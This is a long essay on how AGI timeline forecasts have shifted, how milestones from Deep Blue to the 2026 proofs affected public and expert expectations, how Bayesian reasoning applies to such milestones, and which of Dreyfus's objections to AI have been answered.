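The sharpest revision came in November, mainly because of an estimate by METR rather than a public milestone. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. METR's estimate is rough, since it would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

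The forecasts by Hassabis and Legg, both co-founders of DeepMind, come from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis says he is moving his date nearer, while Legg has hardly moved his in fifteen years. Legg wrote on his blog in 2011, when no program could beat a professional at Go, that his estimate centred on 2028, so the milestones since then were not what persuaded him.

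A celebrated release can make a forecaster more cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that he had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, and that models might handle eight-hour programming tasks by August. After OpenAI released GPT-5, he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without a very large jump.

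### Why the dates differ by decades

The groups differ partly because they are forecasting different things. AI that replaces AI researchers need not practise law, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. The target in the surveys by Grace and colleagues is harder still, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing.

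The institute's dates also depend on a condition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers. The institute asked whether most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, so the experts were partly predicting each other's opinions. The institute had already revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers to a similarly indirect question.

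But definitions can't explain the whole difference. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a target at least as demanding as the institute's AGI. The institute's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. They answered in April and May, before Astra and the major proofs, so they might give earlier dates now. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and one model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

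Forecasters disagree more deeply about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects each improvement to speed up the next, so that AI goes from replacing researchers to outperforming everyone within a year or two. Others expect slow experiments, scarce computing power or the difficulty of other jobs to prevent this. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters to find out where forecasters disagree (METR 2025). METR observed that researchers were getting better at measuring AI's research abilities but still disagreed about what the measurements implied. Two forecasters could therefore accept the same estimate of Anthropic's speed and still give dates decades apart.

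### Thirty years of newspaper articles

Newspapers offer the longest record of public interest in AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate each one for relevance and for optimism about AI's future.

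The share of articles about AI fell after the AI winter of the late 1980s and was lowest in 1995. Deep Blue affected what the articles were about, since chess became one of the topics most closely associated with AI in the late 1990s. But the sharp increase that Fast and Horvitz found began late in 2009, twelve years after Kasparov's defeat and more than a year before Watson's win, so neither victory can have started it. They say the cause is unclear, though the increase followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of scientists on AI's long-term risks.

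Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. However, the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. The study provides little evidence about AlphaGo's effect because its data end a few months after the match. Articles are also only a rough guide to what readers believe.

### AlphaGo in South Korea and China

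AlphaGo's clearest effect was on governments. On 17 March 2016, two days after the match in Seoul ended, South Korea announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. *Nature* reported that President Park Geun-hye called the country lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials had reportedly already been planning a new research institute, so the match explains the timing of the announcement better than the whole policy.

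The link is weaker in China, where the government published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. But the plan came sixteen months after the match, and the American government had published its own AI strategy in the meantime.

The technical achievement and the public reaction came at different times. AlphaGo's private win over Fan Hui in October 2015 surprised specialists. Most of the public learned of the program from the match the following March, for which DeepMind had chosen a famous opponent and offered a million-dollar prize. IBM had staged its contests against Kasparov and the *Jeopardy!* champions similarly. A company that arranges such an event decides when people will notice its progress, so public attention doesn't reliably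 show when the progress occurred.

People who have just read about a milestone may well expect AGI sooner. The non-experts in Walsh's survey were readers of an online article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. Their median date for machines that could do most jobs was 2039, more than twenty years before the experts' median. But people who choose to read about a poker program may already have been optimistic about AI, and Walsh had no earlier answers from them for comparison.

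### The public after ChatGPT

ChatGPT spread without a staged contest. OpenAI's language models had impressed specialists since 2020, but ChatGPT let anyone try one for free. In January 2023, two months after the release, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, which brought the chatbot coverage in the business press too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's rapid adoption prompted much of the research on public attitudes, and that optimistic portrayals in news and entertainment contribute to people's inflated expectations.

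The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37% said it did, and in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 38% did. By August 2023, the figure was 52%. It was still a little over half in 2026, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*. ChatGPT is a likely cause of the increase, given the timing, although alarming news coverage may have contributed as much as people's own use of it. The later milestones apparently made little difference. Being concerned about AI also doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI, since someone may worry about AI because it makes mistakes.

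In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, where 7 means as important as credit cards and 8 means as important as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the public's average barely rose, from 7.18 to 7.25, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

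In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then.

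Both groups had seen the same public milestones, so the milestones are unlikely to explain the difference. Experience at work may explain more of it. Among Americans who used AI in their jobs, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff also knew more about what the company was developing, and many of them would profit if the optimistic forecasts came true.

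## How much should a milestone raise the estimate that AGI is near?

People who have seen the same milestones can still disagree about what one success implies about the rest of intelligence. A milestone is usually some evidence that AGI is near, but the evidence is weaker if the same feat would have been likely with AGI still far off. Several of the famous milestones would have been quite likely in that case.

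### The first-step fallacy

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, as far as he knew, the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. After visiting almost all the American research centres, Bar-Hillel (1960) reported in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that early progress had made many researchers feel that a working system was "just around the corner". An expert reader could often make sense of the output, but the many problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

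Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's later definition of this mistake, which he called the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and feeling assured of reaching the sky. He had made the same point in 1965 about a 1963 AI anthology, whose editors defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

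The inference that a first step will lead to the last needs two premises. Easy and hard problems must lie on one scale, so that solving the easy ones brings us closer to solving the hard ones, and the method that solved the easy ones must keep working on the hard ones. A man climbing a tree to reach the moon satisfies the first premise, since he gets slightly closer, but not the second, since he can't climb past the top of the tree.

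Some successes in AI were like climbing a tree to reach the moon. Word-by-word dictionaries did not lead to good translation programs, and Deep Blue's chess circuits did not lead to a machine that could do anything else. But James Baker's speech program of the 1970s, which estimated the probability of each word from the one before it, hardly looked more promising, and language models use the same basic idea with far more context, data and computing power. Nobody could have told from the early results alone which method would go further. Dreyfus's argument is therefore a good reason not to be certain that an early success will lead to the final goal. It doesn't show that early success is no evidence, because any method that does reach a distant goal will have had early successes too.

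Both critics of the fallacy also made the opposite error. Bar-Hillel believed he had an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, and not only in the near future. He warned against letting a program choose a translation just because it was the most frequent one. IBM's statistical system later relied on similar probabilities, and in 2021 Mitchell listed translation among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

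Dreyfus concluded from AI's difficulties in 1965 that "the boundary is near". One of his examples was a machine that could read ordinary print, which had seemed imminent in 1959 but still did not exist. Software that does this is now commonplace. Anthony Oettinger, who wrote the preface to Dreyfus's book, observed that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it might be normal for hard problems.

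### From logic to probability

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from a milestone is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. A machine with general intelligence would pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a machine has general intelligence, because it may have used a method that works only for that test.

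He illustrates this with a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners of the same colour are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Or it could use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods give the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the computer used. But the second method also settles the puzzle for a larger board, without a new search.

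Roitblat is right that success doesn't prove generality, but it can still be evidence of it. Similarly, a rash makes measles more likely without proving it, and how much more likely depends on how often people without measles get such a rash.

Bayes's rule, which Baker applied to speech, does the same for a milestone. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, meaning it will arrive within ten years. A machine then performs a feat that had a 90% chance of happening if AGI is near. The table starts with 1,000 possible worlds and removes those in which the feat doesn't happen.

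| | AGI near | AGI not near | Chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feat | 100 worlds | 900 worlds | 10% |
| After it, if it had a 60% chance without AGI being near | 90 | 540 | 90 / 630, or about 14% |
| After it, if it had a 20% chance without AGI being near | 90 | 180 | 90 / 270, or about 33% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation still shows what people should be arguing about. The feat can be equally impressive in the last two rows, but it is stronger evidence in the last one because it would seldom have happened if AGI were not near.

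A surprising milestone should raise the estimate that AGI is near only if it would have been less surprising on the assumption that AGI was near. For example, both AI experts and superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, but their surprise alone is not enough reason to think AGI is closer.

Missing a milestone should lower the estimate. If the feat in the last row doesn't happen, 10 worlds remain where AGI is near and 720 where it isn't, so the chance that AGI is near falls to about 1%. Someone who would have treated a computer chess champion in 1967 as strong evidence for Simon's optimism should have treated the lack of one as evidence against it.

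Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can raise an estimate that starts at 0%. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system in a constantly changing environment, and nobody can adequately model such a system. A program that does well on examples like those in its training therefore isn't guaranteed to do well when conditions change. This is true, but its success is still some evidence that it will. They also say no program can reproduce abilities such as dialogue, although language models had already passed for people in short conversations by the time the paper appeared. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes of small talk isn't open-ended dialogue, but an argument for impossibility ought to become less convincing as machines do more of what it seemed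 to rule out.

### Counting the same progress twice

Several milestones in a row can make it seem almost certain that AGI is near. With the percentages in the table's last row, one feat raises the chance from 10% to 33%. A second and third feat with the same percentages would raise it to 69% and then 91%.

This calculation assumes that the feats are independent, which they seldom are. Once AlphaGo had won at Go, DeepMind was likely to succeed at chess and shogi with nearly the same method, however far away AGI was. Suppose that after the first feat, the second has a 95% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it isn't. The second feat then raises the estimate from 33% to only about 35%.

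*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) shows how much treating related pieces of evidence as independent can inflate an estimate. It applies Bayes's rule to seven pieces of evidence to estimate the probability of a singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. In one of its nine categories, the probability starts at 0.85 and reaches 0.999997 after five more pieces of evidence, because each multiplies the odds by at least four. The average over all nine categories is 83%.

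*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a correction that gives related observations less than their full weight. In the table's last row, the feat is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 4.5. If two closely related feats of this strength each multiply the odds by only √4.5, together they multiply them by √4.5 × √4.5 = 4.5, the same as one feat at full weight.

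The proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of autumn 2026 both came from reasoning models, so they are partly evidence of the same advance. DeepMind could reuse its method across games but had to train a new network for each one. By contrast, when one trained model can write programs, translate and win unfamiliar games, its breadth is further evidence, because generality requires breadth.

### Moving the goalposts

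Believers in AGI often complain that critics would not accept any milestone. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. The article adds that chess became less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explains this pattern, known as the AI effect, by saying that people preserve humanity's distinction by downgrading an ability to something mechanical as soon as a machine has it. According to Roitblat, Hofstadter himself argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence.

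*Summits and Goalposts* calls the complaint "too quick" and compares such milestones to false summits. A climber who reaches a ridge and finds higher ground behind it has not moved the summit. Kasparov's belief that a computer chess champion could also write the best plays was a guess about what chess requires. Deep Blue showed the guess was wrong, which is a good reason to stop using chess as a sign of general intelligence.

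Critics may abandon a test merely because a machine has passed it, or because the machine found a shortcut around what the test was meant to measure. One way to tell which is to check when they first objected. Dreyfus separated chess from everyday understanding long before computers played it well, and the ARC Prize Foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Another way is to ask whether critics can identify the shortcut and predict where it will fail. Researchers did this for *Breakout* when they moved the paddle and the program could no longer play. Critics should also be willing to say what would change their minds, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. Those who wait until after each success to object, and then say only that it isn't real intelligence, give others no reason to agree.

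Developers sometimes abandon tests too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. Landgrebe and Smith recount that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which had probably been in their training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Others can check these reasons, and OpenAI's own models did well on the test. Landgrebe and Smith count both findings against the models, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which would have made the models look worse than they were.

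People can also make the standard for AGI easier to meet. The field used to redraw the line between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart, as Musser observes, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. A company that adopts an easier definition of AGI after its model has met it makes the same mistake as a critic who adopts a harder one.

### What makes a milestone good evidence

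If a milestone's strength as evidence depends on how likely it was without AGI being near, then a good milestone rules out other explanations, such as selection. Suppose that companies attempt a hundred impressive feats, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so companies will almost certainly have an impressive feat to announce even if AGI is not near. A feat that somebody named in advance is therefore stronger evidence than one that a company picked out afterwards.

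But naming a milestone encourages people to aim at it. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". How much a milestone should raise the estimate therefore also depends on how much the developers built for the task. Roitblat describes a study that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians who could use the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's instructions, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes, so he thinks the study mainly compared instructions. He goes too far when he says that people solve all the difficult parts and the machine only adjusts its parameters. A pupil also learns by adjusting the connections in her brain, and we don't credit her teachers with everything she later works out.

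The best check on a method made for one test is whether it works on others, as the larger checkerboard shows. Roitblat expected current models to fail at problems that need an insight nobody has published. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that view, but a sceptic who was wrong about mathematics may still be right that AGI is far away. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing ten mental faculties, which would also measure breadth instead of one spectacular result.

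Costs and failures matter because enough money or enough attempts can produce a success that would otherwise be rare. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best entry in a contest with tight limits on computing scored 24%. The paper suggests that progress came as much from spending as from better ideas. That conclusion soon weakened when the winner of the 2026 contest did better than Deep Think had.

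Finally, a system should succeed outside the test. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats good benchmark results as probably necessary but not sufficient for claiming that AGI exists. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that adding more tests helps only if each one measures what people think it measures. Bar-Hillel had seen a similar danger in translations that were smooth and about 95% correct, because readers would have little to tell them which sentences were wrong.

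The table applies these five criteria to the best-known milestones.

| Milestone | Fixed in advance? | Little built for the task? | Transfer to other tasks? | Costs and failures reported? | Success outside the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes, since 1957 | No | Almost none | Largely | No |
| Watson | Yes | No | Some, to other quiz questions | Largely | Poor in medicine |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Partly; it learned its judgment | The method, but not the trained network | Partly | Similar programs lose to odd play |
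| ChatGPT | No | Yes, for most tasks | Wide | Little | Wide use, with many errors |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Unknown | To new games | Yes | Unclear |
| Proofs of 2026 | Old problems, but companies chose which to announce | Apparently | Across mathematics | Sometimes | Weaker at office work |

The criteria don't carry equal weight, so counting how many a milestone meets would be misleading. Deep Blue meets the first very well, but after forty years of work on a known target, with chips made for the purpose, its win was likely whether or not AGI was near. ChatGPT fails the same criterion but is much better evidence, because it could do many things that nobody had built it to do. The two milestones from 2026 are stronger than Deep Blue or Watson on transfer, and the proofs were also much harder to obtain by preparing for a particular test. For both 2026 milestones, the main uncertainty is how much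 the ability helps with work that has no clear rules or checkable answer.

### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years later

Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, to explain why AI kept alternating between excitement and disappointment. She expected the cycle to continue, but no new AI winter had begun by December 2026. She blamed the false hopes on four fallacies, the first being that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She noted that people had called Deep Blue and Watson first steps, and GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell was right that such descriptions are a poor guide, and Deep Blue and Watson led to little. But GPT-3 has turned out better than she suggested, leading to ChatGPT and to models with a far wider range.

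Her warning that tasks easy for people may be hard for machines has held up better. In 2026 AI could settle famous conjectures but still had trouble producing a clean chart in Epoch's house style. However, she also counted holding a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and ChatGPT could do that when it appeared the next year.

Mitchell credits Drew McDermott with identifying another fallacy. In 1976 he complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell extended this to benchmarks named after reading comprehension or language understanding, which had led to headlines that computers read better than people. Her point applies even more clearly to ARC-AGI-3, because the name makes a perfect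 score sound like proof of AGI, which the test's makers say it isn't.

The last belief she calls a fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body or emotions. Her objection now looks weakest in mathematics and programming, where models with no body do work that few people can. She also wrote that deep-learning systems often couldn't apply what they had learned to new situations, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that they sometimes can.

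Mitchell's opening example was the self-driving car. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year, but they did not appear. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

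## Which of Dreyfus's objections have been answered?

Dreyfus claimed that there were things computers could not do, and that they did not understand what they were doing. A milestone such as winning at Go is good evidence of what a machine can do, but weaker evidence that it understands. But Dreyfus linked the two claims, arguing that computers would fail at everyday tasks because they lacked the understanding that people bring to them. Dreyfus, who died in 2017, revised his case in 1992 and 2007, and in some places the later versions are harder to answer than the original.

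### Explicit rules

In 1972 Dreyfus argued that facts and rules about the world could never give a computer human-like intelligence. Twenty years later he thought the argument was over, and he presented the new edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), as a view of "a bygone period of history". He called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for research that starts with impressive results in a small area and then keeps meeting problems its methods can't handle. Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved the approach impossible, but thought hope for it would probably be over by the end of the century.

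Dreyfus was mostly right to doubt that handwritten rules could give a machine general knowledge. No system that people now cite as a sign of AGI got its general knowledge that way. Researchers dealt with his objection mostly by giving up this method. Rules are still useful where people can state the whole problem, as they can in the proof checker Lean.

A neural network also runs on a digital computer, which follows exact rules for adding and multiplying, but these rules contain nothing about the subject the network learns. Dreyfus's example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Its training examples were strings of seven characters, each with the correct pronunciation of the middle one. When researchers trained it from several random starting points, they found no consistent set of features in the hidden units, so it apparently pronounced English without a theory of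 English pronunciation. More recent networks contain some general rules, such as the induction heads in transformers, but the networks learned these rules in training, so nobody had to write them.

### Tacit knowledge

Dreyfus also held that experts rely on know-how they cannot state, so a programmer cannot copy it into a program. Neural networks avoid this problem by learning from examples. He preferred them to symbolic AI, but suspected they were "merely getting [their] deserved chance to fail", because they would not generalise from examples as people do.

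Dreyfus told a story about an army project to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on pictures it had not seen, until the researchers took new ones. They realised that the original pictures showed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, call the story a "legend", and it may never have happened. Fjelland gives a better documented case, a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But its makers had deliberately chosen pictures that would produce this fault, to see whether people would notice it. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is stronger evidence for Dreyfus, since its developer was trying to avoid weaknesses.

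The brothers expected such failures partly for a mathematical reason. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples don't determine them all. Two networks can therefore agree on every training example and disagree on new cases, just as the sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 (by doubling) or with 7 (by adding 1, 2, 3). Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain, and perhaps a human upbringing, to choose the continuation people find reasonable.

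The ARC-AGI puzzles test almost exactly this. Many rules fit the few examples in each puzzle, and the solver has to find the one a person would consider natural. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all scored 98.5% on the original version. The companies trained these models separately, and none of the models is built like a brain. Practice on similar puzzles probably helped, and the models had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is in some ways like an upbringing. In that case, learning from text can do much of what the Dreyfus brothers thought required a brain like ours.

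Dreyfus considered reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction", because the machine doesn't need an expert to tell it the correct action. He cited a backgammon program that had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. He thought that to go much further, such a program would have to judge far more situations than it had practised on, and nobody knew how to make it do so. AlphaGo's value network did this for Go. Computers can therefore have tacit knowledge, which answers this objection. However, a machine may still fail abruptly in a case that would not trouble a much weaker human player.

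### Relevance and common sense

Dreyfus gave the most weight to the problem of deciding which facts are relevant. In one of his examples, a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics sends in a substitute batter, who wins the game. The team's owner complains that the substitute has the lower batting average. The manager replies that the substitute has a higher average in day games, and the owner answers that he does badly against left-handed pitchers. More statistics would only prolong the argument, because the manager needs a sense of which ones matter in this game.

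A program could try to learn this by recording how results vary with each feature of a situation, but some features matter only in combination. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 435 pairs and more than a billion (2³⁰) possible situations, and in real life the list of possible features is endless.

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) asked how any system, including a brain, could respond to what matters without representing everything. Researchers call one version of this the frame problem. Suppose a program keeps a description of a classroom, and someone opens a window. The program has to work out which parts of its description are now out of date. A teacher never wonders whether the open window has changed the writing on the blackboard, but a program with a list of facts must either check such possibilities or have a rule for ignoring them. If it has a rule, it must also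 work out when the rule applies.

Some researchers had tried to avoid the problem by building machines in the spirit of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT kept no internal description of the world and consulted their sensors instead. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but the robots could respond only to a few fixed features, as ants do. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to objects according to their use at that moment. They had decided beforehand what could matter, so Pengi never had to learn it.

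Dreyfus found a more promising answer in Walter Freeman's research on how rabbits recognise smells. When a hungry rabbit finds a carrot by smell, connections strengthen in the part of its brain that handles smells. The next time it smells a carrot, activity across that whole region settles into a particular pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman thought that the pattern depends on what the smell means to the rabbit, and that learning a new smell slightly shifts all the other patterns. On this account, past experience has already changed how the rabbit responds, so it doesn't search a store of facts for the relevant ones. Dreyfus thought the same might be true of someone betting on a horse race who realises that the jockey's quarrel with the owner matters, an ability he had earlier found almost magical.

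A transformer resembles Freeman's rabbit in some ways. It has no separate compartment for each fact, training on one subject can change its responses on others, and attention works out anew for each passage which words bear on which others. Unlike the rabbit, it has no needs, and Dreyfus would hardly have called it Heideggerian. But it can use context to settle what a word means, which he thought computers couldn't do. If you give a current chatbot Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, it will normally take "pen" to mean a playpen in a story about a nursery and a writing pen in one about a spy's gadgets. The sentence is famous enough to be in the training text, but chatbots also routinely handle new sentences of this kind.

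Models are less good at judging relevance over a long piece of work, as their results at Epoch showed. This objection has therefore been largely answered for understanding ordinary language, but only partly for deciding what to do.

### Fjelland's defence of Dreyfus

Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, argued in 2020 that Dreyfus had been right about AGI. He discusses Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo as milestones that helped give the impression that AGI was "around the corner". All were advances in narrow AI, which in his view are not advances in AGI. He argues that AGI is impossible in principle because computers are not in the world and therefore cannot deal with causes.

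Much of the AI of the 2010s looked for correlations in large collections of data. Google, for example, used people's searches to track flu faster than doctors could report it. In 2013 its system reported twice as many flu-related visits to doctors as the US health authorities did, probably because some of the searches were correlated with winter rather than flu. Correlation is also symmetric, so it can't show whether A causes B or B causes A. To find out, Fjelland says, someone has to change A and see what happens. He thinks a computer can't do this because it has no body.

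Fjelland uses "being in the world" to mean growing up, belonging to a culture and acting in it. He borrows an example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist treats many patients who have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of people who want to hurt them. They all get worse despite his efforts. Nobody can make sense of this without knowing that his office is in Buchenwald, the Nazi concentration camp.

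Fjelland also tested Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual contest based on the Turing test five times. He asked it whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly but called the question dumb. When he asked why, it changed the subject, and when he tried again later, it asked why it existed. Fjelland says any child could have explained why the question was dumb.

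Mitsuku's failure on the test is weak evidence about AI in general. It mainly shows the limits of handwritten rules, because Mitsuku chose its replies from patterns that its author had written by hand. GPT-3 appeared in the same spring that a journal accepted Fjelland's paper, and five years later GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test. Fjelland's claim about narrow AI is right for Deep Blue but doubtful for AlphaGo, because developers later trained reasoning models in much the same way as AlphaGo.

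### The mini Turing test

Fjelland's argument about causes relies on *The Book of Why* (2018) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. They proposed a "mini Turing test", which a machine would pass if it could answer questions about causes correctly and easily, as a three-year-old can. They thought learning programs had made no progress towards this in thirty years.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe ones.

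| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| All cases | 58 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

- Association: how often do patients who take the drug recover? The answer is 58%, compared with 72% of the others, so the drug looks harmful.
- Intervention: what would happen if the doctors gave it to everyone? Half of the severe cases and 90% of the mild ones would recover, or 70% overall. If nobody got the drug, 40% and 80% would recover, or 60% overall. The drug helps.
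- Counterfactual: would a particular patient who took the drug and did not recover have recovered without it? The table alone can't settle this.

The CLadder benchmark contains about 10,000 problems of this kind. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), even leading models made systematic errors on its questions about interventions and counterfactuals, although each question supplied all the information needed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that reasoning models have since narrowed the gap, but that their performance falls sharply when testers rename the variables or use unfamiliar causal structures. It says most researchers therefore attribute the improvement to better imitation of causal language. *RAudit* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether models understand causes or are only "causal parrots".

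A model that only repeats patterns from its training text should do badly at finding an unknown cause by experiment. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the model could run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. The researchers assigned the controls their causal roles at random, so a model could not rely on what it had read about greenhouses. To succeed, a model had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the cause.

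GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. But when simple questions named the cause and effect to investigate, Gemini got 96% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%. Astra, the best at repairs, got only 62% in the same setup. Answering a causal question and deciding what to investigate are evidently different abilities.

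These results count against Fjelland, because the models intervened and sometimes found the cause. The greenhouse was simulated, and he could object to that, but an agent does the same thing to a real system when it changes one line of a program and reruns the tests. The results fit Dreyfus's view better. Models that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so they usually failed by not trying the right control, dose or combination, which is a matter of judging what is relevant. Astra repaired only 6% of systems with two independent causes.

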